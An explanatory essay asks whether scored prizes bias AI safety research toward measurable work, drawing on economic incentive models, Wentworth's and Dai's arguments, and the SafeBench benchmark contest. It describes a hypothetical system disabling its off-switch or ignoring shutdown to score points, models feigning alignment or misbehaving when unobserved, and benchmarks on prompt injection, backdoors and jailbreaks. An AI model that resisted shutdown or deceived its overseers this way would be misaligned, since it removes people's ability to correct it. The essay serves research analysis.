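# Do prizes bias AI safety research toward measurable, incremental results?

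## What an inducement prize rewards, and which safety problems can be scored

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal, or to whoever does best against it by a deadline. The British government offered one in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude, and sponsors have since offered them for private spaceflight, driverless cars and efficient refrigerators. More recently, they have offered prizes for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm and to keep the most capable ones under human control. Some of these prizes are scored, meaning that a numerical test result decides who gets the money. Scoring suits some safety problems far better than others, which raises the worry that prizes draw researchers toward small, measurable gains and away from questions that nobody yet knows how to test.

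### How an inducement prize works

The sponsor of an inducement prize publishes a target, defines what counts as reaching it, and leaves the method open. Entrants fund their own work, and the sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds, so it doesn't have to predict what the work will cost or who is best placed to do it. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs such contests, cites the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The teams spent more than $100 million between them. Such spending can make sense because entrants often want the credibility that comes with winning, which helps them find investors and later work.

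The same arrangement puts the risk on the entrants. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, points out that a would-be innovator may be too poor or too cautious to finance research for only a chance at a prize. A five-year project that may produce nothing is hard to fund out of pocket, however large the prize. With a grant, the funder picks an applicant and pays for the work in advance, whether or not anything comes of it. An honour such as the Nobel Prize rewards an achievement that nobody specified beforehand.

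How well a prize works, then, depends largely on how closely the published target matches what the sponsor wants. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams describes a $30 million prize that American electric utilities offered in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the next year. But the utilities had tied most of the money to sales of at least 250,000 units by 1997, sales fell short, and Whirlpool never collected. Without the sales condition, the utilities would have paid in full for a refrigerator that met every specification but that too few people wanted. Adding conditions can also make a prize too hard to win. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents a use, and was simple enough for a health worker with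 a primary education. Nobody ever claimed the money, and at least one analyst blamed the number of requirements. It is easier to match the target to the sponsor's goal in mathematics. The Wolfskehl prize, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, left little room for a gap between the two.

Prizes also differ in how they pick a winner. A first-past-the-post prize, such as those for the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which date from 2000, goes to whoever first reaches a fixed objective. A best-score prize goes to whoever has the best score at the deadline. One commenter on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a 2022 review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argued that a fixed objective can motivate people for decades but must be specified very exactly, while a fixed deadline allows a vaguer goal but risks attracting no good entries. A juried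 prize, decided by a panel or a single judge, lets a sponsor reward qualities that no test captures, though Delaney warns that entrants may learn to please the judges.

A single contest can use both methods. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (2026), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), announced a contest on small neural networks with random weights. Each entrant writes an algorithm that receives a network's weights and estimates its average output over random inputs. Entries must stay within a limit on computation, and the one with the lowest mean squared error wins. In later rounds, with at least $100,000 at stake, the organisers plan one prize for the best-performing entry and another for their favourite algorithmic contribution described in a technical report. They say a top score might not be enough for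 them because they do not know whether they can draw general lessons from strong entries that language models mostly wrote.

Retroactive prizes pay for work already done, in the hope that researchers will come to expect more such prizes. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Max Harms (2026) announced $48,000 of these in September, on top of $27,000 in July, for research on AI systems that accept correction. Harms was the only judge.

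### Which safety problems come with a score

In the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality. Carlsmith is asking whether AI systems could take over alignment research, but a prize sponsor faces the same difficulty in recognising a winning entry.

Some tasks are what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, where one clear metric measures progress. One example is defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A tester runs a fixed set of attacks and measures the share that succeed. If a new defence cuts that share from 20 percent to 5, there is little room to dispute that it works better against those attacks. A sponsor could write the target in one line and have a computer rank the entries overnight.

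Ordinary empirical science also produces plenty of numbers, but no single number measures its worth. For example, a team studying how training generalises might train a model to answer honestly where people can check the answers, then test whether it stays honest where checking is hard. Other researchers will ask whether the experiment was well run, whether the team's interpretation fits earlier results, and what that interpretation predicts about the next experiment. These questions are less precise, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, because experiments keep providing feedback and mathematics and logic sometimes help. A juried prize can therefore rely on researchers' judgment, while a scored prize has to isolate some part of the research that a test can rank.

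Conceptual research can't be settled by experiments or proofs. People can check it only by thinking and arguing until they come to a view. Carlsmith's central examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates, where disagreement tends to persist, and some alignment research looks similar. Defining corrigibility, which means an AI system's acceptance of correction, is a good example because the difficulty is easy to see in a small case.

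Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone shuts it down first. It can give up 1 point to disable the off-switch and end up with 9, or ignore the request to stop and earn all 10. Both options score higher than complying. Forbidding them does not help much, because a capable system may find others that its designers never listed. The problem is to define, in general, what sort of goal would give the system no reason to look for them. Rubi Hudson (2025) wrote in *Corrigibility Transformation* that researchers had made little progress on defining useful goals of this kind since 2015, when an earlier paper set out what a solution should achieve.

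Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the prospect of correction through proper channels never changes which actions are best for the system. To build such a goal, Hudson lets the system refuse correction without penalty and gives each action the score it would get under the original goal if the system did refuse. The system gets a small bonus for accepting correction anyway, and it maximises the total one step at a time. In the example, disabling the switch now scores at most 9 plus the bonus, while doing the task and accepting correction scores 10 plus the bonus, so the system does the task and accepts correction.

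Hudson proved that the recipe satisfies the definition and tested it on simple navigation puzzles. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models writing code. Neither the proof nor the tests can show that this was the right definition to satisfy. Researchers still disagree about quite basic cases. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) asks what a corrigible system should do if it watches the person it answers to die. Harms used to think it should shut itself down, and now thinks it should stop acting but stay aware, because a mistaken system is easier to correct if it can still listen. Others hold the old position, and it is hard to see how a leaderboard could settle the disagreement.

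A problem stops being conceptual once someone finds a way to test it. Carlsmith notes that researchers once discussed mostly in theory whether a system might feign good behaviour during training, which is called deceptive alignment, but can now test parts of the problem on real models. Whether a problem is long-horizon is a separate question. Solutions to long-horizon problems would take years to prove useful, or would matter only for systems that do not exist yet, so a contest lasting a few months may be unable to judge them even when the problem is thoroughly empirical.

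Williams found widespread agreement among economists and policy writers that prizes suit basic research poorly, because sponsors can seldom define the desired output in advance. Rethink Priorities reached a similar view about alignment in a deliberately quick 2022 investigation. It found that successful prizes have often had a clear "victory state", which favours empirical work over alignment theory. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. These arguments concern where scored prizes are useful, not whether they do damage elsewhere.

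### The alleged bias

The charge that prizes bias AI safety research toward measurable, incremental results draws on two older ideas. The first is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke, retold in Columbia Business School's *Beware Streetlight Effect*, about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp although he lost them in a dark alley across the street.

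People can also have good reasons to search where the light is. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a group of people choosing among projects of low, medium or high value, where nobody knows a project's value until someone tries it. If they learn at the outset that one project has medium value, and that is more than an untried project is worth on average, each of them does best to choose it. Nobody then explores the other projects, so nobody finds the best one. In a laboratory version with five options, revealing a medium-value one cut the chance of finding the best outcome by 56 percent. The paper reports the same pattern in genetics, where, across 3,864 diseases, those with promising but second-rate early gene findings were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with poor early findings.

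That study examined a streetlight effect caused by data about past discoveries, not by prize money. A prize raises the private payoff of a known project, which is the condition the model depends on. But it also makes entrants compete, and the effect weakened as competition grew. The result therefore makes a streetlight effect from prizes plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to move it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, as Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* recounts. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the familiar wording, written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern was thinking of examinations. If a ministry ranks schools by exam marks,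 teachers have reason to drill past papers, and marks can rise faster than understanding. In safety research, a team that tuned its defence to the published attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones would be an instance of Goodhart's law. A field that concentrated on jailbreak rates because corrigibility was too hard to score would be an instance of the streetlight effect.

The complaint about prizes therefore bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

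- Sponsors choose problems that they can score.
- Researchers move to those problems, and leave more important work to do so.
- Entrants raise the score without solving the problem that it stands for.

Harms (2026) says in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that nearly all AI safety funding goes to evaluations of models, control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do) and interpretability (the study of models' inner workings). If that is right, grants have the same bias, and prizes may only be following it. One exception is Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* (first prize $20,000, deadline 1 May 2027), which invites predictions and design principles as well as experiments on how AI systems treat one another.

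Whether a prize draws researchers away from theory depends on where its entrants come from. Rethink Priorities thought that a prize for more engineering-focused work might take hours from theory, but also that a big prize might attract brilliant people from other fields. Those newcomers would not be taking time from alignment theory. Delaney rightly lists diverted effort and badly specified win conditions as separate risks, since entrants could game the score even in a contest that diverted nobody. People also disagree about how much any diversion would matter. Carlsmith has met some who think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that counts, and others who think it basically irrelevant.

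There are three views on these claims. One is that scored prizes distort safety research by drawing money and prestige toward problems that can be scored and away from conceptual ones, which can't. Another is that the field can't progress without measurable targets. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) makes a similar argument about physics, that researchers should work on tractable problems to build the tools they need for harder ones. The third is that contest design is at fault, as Challenge Works argues about failed prizes in general, and that sponsors can avoid most of the harm by choosing the target and the judging process more carefully.

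## The case that scored prizes pull safety research toward the measurable

The case against scored prizes draws on general economic models of incentive pay. In older models, a worker had a single task, and a reward for measured output made the worker try harder at it but also exposed the worker to risk, because pay then depended partly on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the worker several tasks, so a reward for one also changes how much attention the worker gives to the others.

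Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They showed that the opponents could be right, and that a flat salary can be the best contract even when the measure of the rewarded task is perfectly reliable. So an accurate score on one problem can draw effort away from another, even if nobody games the test.

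### Two kinds of work and one prize

Suppose a safety researcher puts effort e₁ into a problem that has a score, such as defending a model against jailbreaks, and effort e₂ into a conceptual one, such as defining corrigibility. The effort costs the researcher

½e₁² + ½e₂² + g·e₁·e₂.

The squared terms make each extra unit of work on a problem harder than the one before. The number g measures how much the two kinds of work interfere with each other. The researcher cares about both problems and values a unit of work on either at 1. A prize adds b to the value of each unit of scored work. No real prize pays by the unit, but the effect is similar. If another week on an entry raises the chance of winning $100,000 by two percentage points, the prize adds $2,000 to that week's expected value. The credibility from winning also adds to b.

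The researcher keeps adding effort to each problem until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. For the scored problem that happens when e₁ + g·e₂ = 1 + b, and for the conceptual one when e₂ + g·e₁ = 1. Solving the two equations together gives

e₁ = (1 + b − g) / (1 − g²) and e₂ = (1 − g − g·b) / (1 − g²).

| Prize per unit (b) | Scored effort if g = 0.5 | Conceptual effort if g = 0.5 | Total effort if g = 0.5 | Conceptual effort if g = 0 |
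|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 |

When g is 0.5, conceptual effort falls by half and then to zero as the prize grows. Total effort keeps rising, so a sponsor who counted entries or hours worked would miss the drop in conceptual effort. The size of the prize has no effect on conceptual effort when g is 0.

The effect of a prize therefore depends on g, which measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. For a full-time researcher with a fixed working week, they mostly do. At the extreme, where g is 1, every hour spent on one problem is an hour less for the other, and even a tiny prize draws all of the researcher's effort to the problem that carries it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use that assumption to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can check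 the date but can't write a contract about care or good advice. If the job is worthless without those, any bonus for finishing on time does more harm than good.

For a security engineer who enters a jailbreak contest at weekends and would never have worked on alignment theory, g is close to zero. It can also be negative, because someone who spends months attacking a model for a leaderboard may come to understand deception better and find conceptual work easier. With g at −0.5, conceptual effort rises from 2 to 2.67 as the prize goes from 0 to 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same allowance for teachers, arguing that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking. Determining the right value of g requires evidence about what researchers drop when a prize appears.

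A fall in conceptual effort also doesn't prove that the prize was a mistake. With g at 0.5, the researcher gives up one unit of conceptual work for every two units of scored work gained, which some sponsors would gladly accept. In this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus at the value to the sponsor of a unit of scored work, minus g times the value of a unit of conceptual work, or closer to zero if luck affects the score. If both are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5, and a bonus of 1 leaves the sponsor and researcher together no better off than no bonus. If conceptual work is worth twice as much as scored work, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth three times as much, the best bonus is negative, so the sponsor should pay people to avoid the scored problem. Carlsmith has acquaintances who think that only conceptual alignment research counts and others who think it is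 irrelevant. Both groups could accept this model and still set very different prizes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) suggest that an employer facing this problem give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary, or restrict what employees may do on the side. Holmström (2016) likewise stressed in his economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, how much firms rely on tools other than money. But a research field has no employer to do these things. A company that offers a jailbreak prize gets better defences, while an institute elsewhere loses the corrigibility work, so the company has little reason to keep the prize small. The nearest case in the 1991 paper is a salesperson whose results are hard to measure and who could earn commissions by selling another firm's products. They advise hiring the salesperson in-house and forbidding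 the outside selling. An institute that pays salaries for theory might forbid its staff to enter contests, but nobody can do the same for graduate students and independent researchers.

Firms seem to behave as if the problem were real. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force was how hard it was to measure one person's sales. They also point to hamburger chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but other explanations might fit them too, and none of this evidence concerns researchers.

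### Who stays in the field

The multitask model describes how one person divides up a week. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how a whole field could drift toward easy problems even if nobody responded to incentives as the model predicts. The post is about grants, training programmes and recruitment, not prizes.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with similar backgrounds and a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly realizes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results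 and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck, but it is much easier to measure whether he has produced something than whether his work helps humanity survive.

The effect compounds over time. Suppose a hundred newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 60 percent of those on hard problems leave for lack of results, compared with 10 percent of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. Alice made no mistake in leaving, and funders who stop paying for work without results may not be making one either. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since this selection happens whether or not they are.

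Another explanation is psychological. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that a system that tampers with its own sensors could hide the failures researchers need to learn from. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trusting the sensors, can't see where to begin, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. She then tells herself that this is a useful step. Wentworth thinks arguing people out of such a justification achieves little, because they soon find another.

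All of this assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things. Wentworth acknowledges that the post takes this for granted and refers readers elsewhere for the argument, including to a survey of research plans by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares's central worry is a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities extend to many new domains but the properties that had kept it safe do not. Soares finds that most of the plans either assume this problem away or try to get around it. Soares is more favorable toward interpretability but thinks its researchers are aiming for lower, more achievable targets, which is close to the streetlight complaint.

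Soares describes the survey as a view of one person's thinking and not a full argument, so it is a rather weak basis for judging an entire field. It also fits poorly with the story of Alice, because Soares counts a plan built on eliciting latent knowledge among those that assume away the hard part, whereas Wentworth uses the same topic as the example of a hard problem that people abandon.

### Replies to Wentworth

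The post drew many replies, often sharp ones. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, compared the situation to early language models. Specialists in language and vision used to say that neural networks picked up only the surface of language, and that making them bigger brought them no closer to real understanding. Gao thinks this was partly right and that the networks are still rather shallow in some ways, but they turned out to be very large progress. Work toward a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on its hardest part. Gao agreed that most alignment work is poor, but said that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, and that field has still moved alarmingly fast.

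Wentworth answered that the popularity of bad work was a bigger problem than its quantity, and that research should be judged by whether it would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet foresee. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI generally. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and a paper on how language models improve with scale drew almost no notice when it appeared, though it is now seen as one of the most important of its time. The two partly agreed about interpretability, which Wentworth thought could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

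The analogy is good evidence against claims to know in advance which measurable work will lead nowhere, but it is less useful against Wentworth's worry about measurement. Anyone could confirm with a test that a bigger language model predicted text better, regardless of academic taste. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a method will keep a system safe once it is more capable than the people overseeing it, so safety researchers who followed their scores could go wrong for longer without finding out.

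Another commenter defended choosing problems partly because someone can make progress on them. What Wentworth calls streetlighting is often just an efficient way to choose, the commenter argued, and goes wrong only when researchers fail to consider relevance as well. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones, so most of them must be mistaken, and a theorist who refuses to switch problems may spend years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that this had historically been as large a failing as streetlighting, and gave the example of decision theory, which took up perhaps 30 percent of alignment researchers' time around 2018. The commenter thought even that was partly a streetlight effect, because decision theory was the subject MIRI could best hire for.

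The same reply points out that research on a "core hard problem" often can't begin until someone turns the problem into a defined task. "We don't know what goes on inside these networks," for example, is an observation, and simplifying the problem is a standard way to turn it into a task. Carol's excuses may therefore describe good research practice, provided that she or someone else eventually returns to the harder version.

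Yet this commenter does blame incentives, mostly from academic publishing, for streetlighting, and proposes paying researchers more when their results are hard for outsiders to appreciate. Reviewing Wentworth's post about a year later, the commenter stood by these views and again granted that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment through university clubs and wants people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. MATS, one of the training programmes, weakened that diagnosis by replying that only about a fifth of its recent scholars were undergraduates. The commenter defends tractability but therefore supports the case against scored prizes better than Wentworth does, because if skilled people follow bad incentives as readily as anyone else, it matters a good deal which results earn money.

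Other commenters pointed to the lack of feedback in theoretical work. One worried that theorists cannot reliably tell whether a result is leading to something useful or is only elegant mathematics. Another thought the field's biggest intellectual failure was waiting so long to experiment on real models, because early arguments relied on analogies and idealised agents, some with unlimited computing power. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people can tell when ideas make sense by thinking hard enough about them. The lasting disagreements Carlsmith describes suggest that thinking hard does not lead people to agree very quickly.

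This reply most weakens the case against scored prizes because it implies that some pull toward the measurable is healthy, though it doesn't show how strong the pull should be. A commenter more sympathetic to theory noted that when good work stays obscure for years, funders struggle in practice to decide whom to support and applicants struggle to argue for themselves. A scored prize spares funders that decision by excluding such work.

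### From Wentworth's argument to prizes

A scored prize selects by output more strictly than almost any grant. A researcher who reports why a problem resists the obvious approaches might persuade a grant-maker to fund another year of work, but has nothing to enter in a scored contest. A researcher with a result that can be scored gets a place on the leaderboard, perhaps some money, and a line on the next application. If the sponsor runs the contest every year, the people who remain to advise on the next target will mostly be researchers who produce scorable results.

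This can happen even if g is not positive. Suppose a prize attracts only outsiders, as Rethink Priorities thought a big one might, and takes no hours away from conceptual research. The results still determine which newcomers leave with money and a reputation, and so which can afford to stay in the field. Over ten years, that selection could shape the field more than the hours diverted in the first month.

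Company sponsors may add a bias of their own. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI lab who consults two safety thinkers and endorses the one whose views leave more room for racing ahead. A company choosing a prize target will similarly be attracted to a problem it could solve without slowing down.

How much a prize adds to this bias is less clear, since grant-makers and journals already favour people with results. Replacing a grant programme with a contest changes little if the programme was nearly as strict. Wentworth also thinks recruitment is the main cause, which implies that abolishing every scored prize would leave most of the problem in place.

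### Solving the problems that leaders can see

A prize might avoid both of these effects and still do harm, if Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, is right about how companies decide to release AI systems. Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers understand it and so are unlikely to allow a release while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release a system without solving it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

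Dai had the idea in November 2025, prompted by unease at the news that Carlsmith was going to work on alignment at Anthropic. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, and realised that this was really a wish for more people to work on the problems that leaders overlook.

Suppose leaders will release a powerful system once every problem they can see looks solved. Researchers will solve the only visible problem in six years and a hidden one in five, so the release comes in year six, with both solved. Now suppose a prize brings in talented outsiders, who solve the visible problem in four years. The release then comes in year four, a year before the hidden problem is solved. If the prize also drew people away from the hidden problem, so that it took seven years, the gap would be three years. But if somebody makes the leaders understand the hidden problem, they will wait until it is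 solved. That is why Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, and a better use of effort than working directly on either kind of problem.

So bringing in new people does not work here, though it was the best answer to the multitask model. The outsiders in the example took no time from anyone else's research, but they made matters worse because they were good at their work.

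Dai's subject is what researchers should work on, not prizes, but Dai remarks that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders fail to see. A prize sponsor is a funder that must put its target in writing, which it cannot do for a problem it has not noticed. A scored prize also needs a test, which rules out more problems.

The two categories do not match exactly. The Alignment Research Center's contest on random neural networks has a precise score, yet few ministers would delay a product over it. Leaders can also understand a danger well when nobody knows how to score progress on it. And a new test can make an obscure problem visible. A company might find a published figure for how often its own model deceives people harder to ignore than an essay about deception. By Dai's reasoning, designing such a test could be among the best uses of a prize, and improving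 the number afterward among the worst. A commenter on the post reaches nearly the same conclusion, that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders understand the problem, if other problems remain hidden from them.

The most serious objection in the comments is to what one commenter called the halt assumption, that leaders will hold back a system because of a problem they can see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders release systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes the released system less dangerous without hastening its release. The same commenter suggested that more legible problems might also be more important, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce talent to questions that others had neglected for good reason. Many philosophical questions could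 perhaps wait until after advanced AI arrives, as long as the first such systems accept correction.

One incident can't show that visible problems never delay a release, and Dai's argument requires only that they sometimes do. But the size of the effect matters, and even people who agree on the history disagree widely about it. The usual test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, has offered the wild guess that his part in RLHF and early language models there from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A critic thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as some $10 billion of investment would, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. If a technique that important sped up the arrival of powerful AI by only days, a typical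 jailbreak prize would hardly change the timing.

Wentworth, commenting on Dai's post, worried little about lost time and more about how often people solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. RLHF was again the main example. A model that has learned to please its raters will show fewer of the noticeable faults that might have warned them of others. A scored prize could have the same effect if the winning method taught a model to behave well in whatever way the test checked.

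Dai also attributes a counterargument to Christiano, noting that it is a paraphrase. Solving a less legible problem, such as aligning systems much more capable than today's, may first require solving more legible ones, such as aligning existing models. People who work on RLHF would then be acquiring the knowledge and skills that the harder problem requires. In the multitask model, this would mean that g is negative. In the example with the two release dates, an early solution to the visible problem would also shorten the work on the hidden one, perhaps by enough to close the gap.

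Dai would dispute the details of that dependency, and doubts that the existing approaches to the harder problem are very promising. Dai would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be both safer and more valuable to work on. People recognise a prerequisite most easily when they already know what it leads to, and nobody has yet worked out the prerequisites for a problem that hardly anyone has noticed.

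## The case that measurable targets are what lets safety research progress

Dai advises working on dangers that few people have noticed. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had argued in 2022 that researchers make little progress on a danger until they can measure it. Their approach, which they called pragmatic AI safety, favours problems where experiments soon show whether an idea works, provided the work doesn't also make AI systems more capable in general.

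Hendrycks and Woodside think the best projects lie between order and chaos, because other people have already made the easy gains in well-ordered areas, and researchers in chaotic ones can't grasp the main problem clearly enough to make progress. They consider much of the work on distant AI risks chaotic. Designing a metric brings order to part of a chaotic area, so that other people can join in and see whether they are making progress.

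### Reasoning from the limiting case

In much of alignment theory, researchers start by assuming a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, and ask how anyone could prove it safe. Hendrycks and Woodside call this asymptotic reasoning, because it concerns what happens in the limit, and they think it leads researchers to reject useful work too readily. If a team builds a detector that catches AI systems lying, a theorist may object that a sufficiently intelligent system would fool it. But detectors will improve too, so the outcome depends on how far ahead the lying system is and whether it or the detector is improving faster.

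A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect. Raising its reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent cuts failures to a tenth. Hendrycks and Woodside take this attitude from information security, where engineers depend on encryption that nobody has proved unbreakable and try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. Research that accepts only proof gets very little feedback, and it may have no tested solutions to offer if a crisis makes governments suddenly want them.

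One obvious objection is that a web server can survive one failure in ten thousand, while humanity might not survive a single failure by a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Woodside answer that many partial safeguards can still lower the probability of extinction. They concede that one system far more intelligent than all the others could get past most defences, and they want the world to avoid that situation. Soares worries that a sudden jump in capability, which he calls the sharp left turn, could create roughly that situation. So a good part of the dispute is about how AI will develop, which no rule about research methods can settle. Theorists also disagree among themselves about measurable targets, and the Alignment Research Center has turned to problems with well-defined metrics.

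The condition about capability matters as much as the call for measurement. Hendrycks and Woodside illustrate it with anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a team could report progress on safety after merely training a stronger classifier. On the trend Hendrycks and Woodside plotted, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 percent on anomaly detection. They want research that raises the whole trend line, so that a model of any given accuracy becomes safer.

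They also considered an early version of Dai's objection, that safety work can hasten releases. They judged this effect very small compared with that of working on capability directly, but did not measure it.

### Paying for a new test

*Devising ML Metrics*, also from 2022 and by the same two authors, was published by the Center for AI Safety and explains what makes researchers adopt a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. The test should be easy to run and produce a single number. Models should score low on it at first, and it should have enough questions to reveal a 1 percent improvement. On a test with 40 questions, the score of a model that gets about half of them right will typically vary by 8 percentage points through luck alone. With 2,500 questions, it will typically vary by 1 point.

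They also advise against using human graders, partly because of the cost and partly because it suggests that the designers have no clear idea of what good performance is. That may be right for a benchmark, but as a rule for choosing research it would exclude most conceptual problems.

The Center for AI Safety later paid for new benchmarks through a contest called SafeBench, which ran from March 2024 to February 2025 with $250,000 in prizes from Schmidt Sciences. An earlier contest, announced in *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, had offered up to $500,000 and would have accepted an idea without a finished test, but its organisers cancelled it, apparently for lack of funding. SafeBench required a paper, or a detailed write-up with source code. An online listing, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, gives six criteria: whether the benchmark clearly assessed safety, whether progress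 on it would be beneficial, how finely it distinguished results, how easy it was to evaluate, whether it was suitably difficult, and whether it came with code. Entrants also had to separate safety clearly from capability.

A panel of four judges, including Hendrycks, chose the eight winners from nearly 100 entries. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes the winners.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
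|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable models are to attackers who plant hidden triggers in them |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
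| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a model's internal workings reveal that it misbehaves when nobody is likely to notice |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct mistakes in biology lab protocols |

Each SafeBench entry was a new benchmark, so nobody could win by raising a score on an existing one. Judges had to decide whether what it measured was worth measuring, which made SafeBench a juried prize for building targets that later scored prizes might use. It also rewarded some conceptual work. Hendrycks and Woodside think the hardest part of making a benchmark is turning a vague idea into a metric. Poser, for example, starts from the worry that a model might only pretend to be aligned, and provides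 324 pairs of models to test for this. In each pair, one model always behaves well and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. Other researchers can now check whether their methods can tell the two apart by examining the models' internals.

Paying for new measures is a good answer to the charge that researchers study only what they can already measure. In practice, most of the new measures were similar to existing ones. The Center for AI Safety reported that robustness, which includes resistance to attacks, was the most popular category among entries. The judges praised the three first-prize winners for their relevance to present-day challenges and their large datasets. The organisers singled out Poser and SAD as unusual and hoped for more like them, but both had won second prizes. None of the eight winners tests what corrigibility should mean.

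### What became of the winners

Several of the benchmarks were put to serious use. Anthropic and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes used Cybench in their tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prizes can't have caused much of this use, since the newsletter announcing the winners already listed Cybench's users and CAISI had published its tests three months earlier. Entrants could also submit papers they would have written anyway. A sum of $50,000 divided equally among Cybench's 27 authors is less than $2,000 each.

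Models also quickly reached scores near the maximum on the benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises it was given in each of ten trials, and that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. That June, AI Benchmark Hub's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 93.1 percent on CVE-Bench. Both benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so these high scores were warnings and did not mean that anyone had solved a safety problem. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores near the maximum had made it hard to see how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, until newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap.

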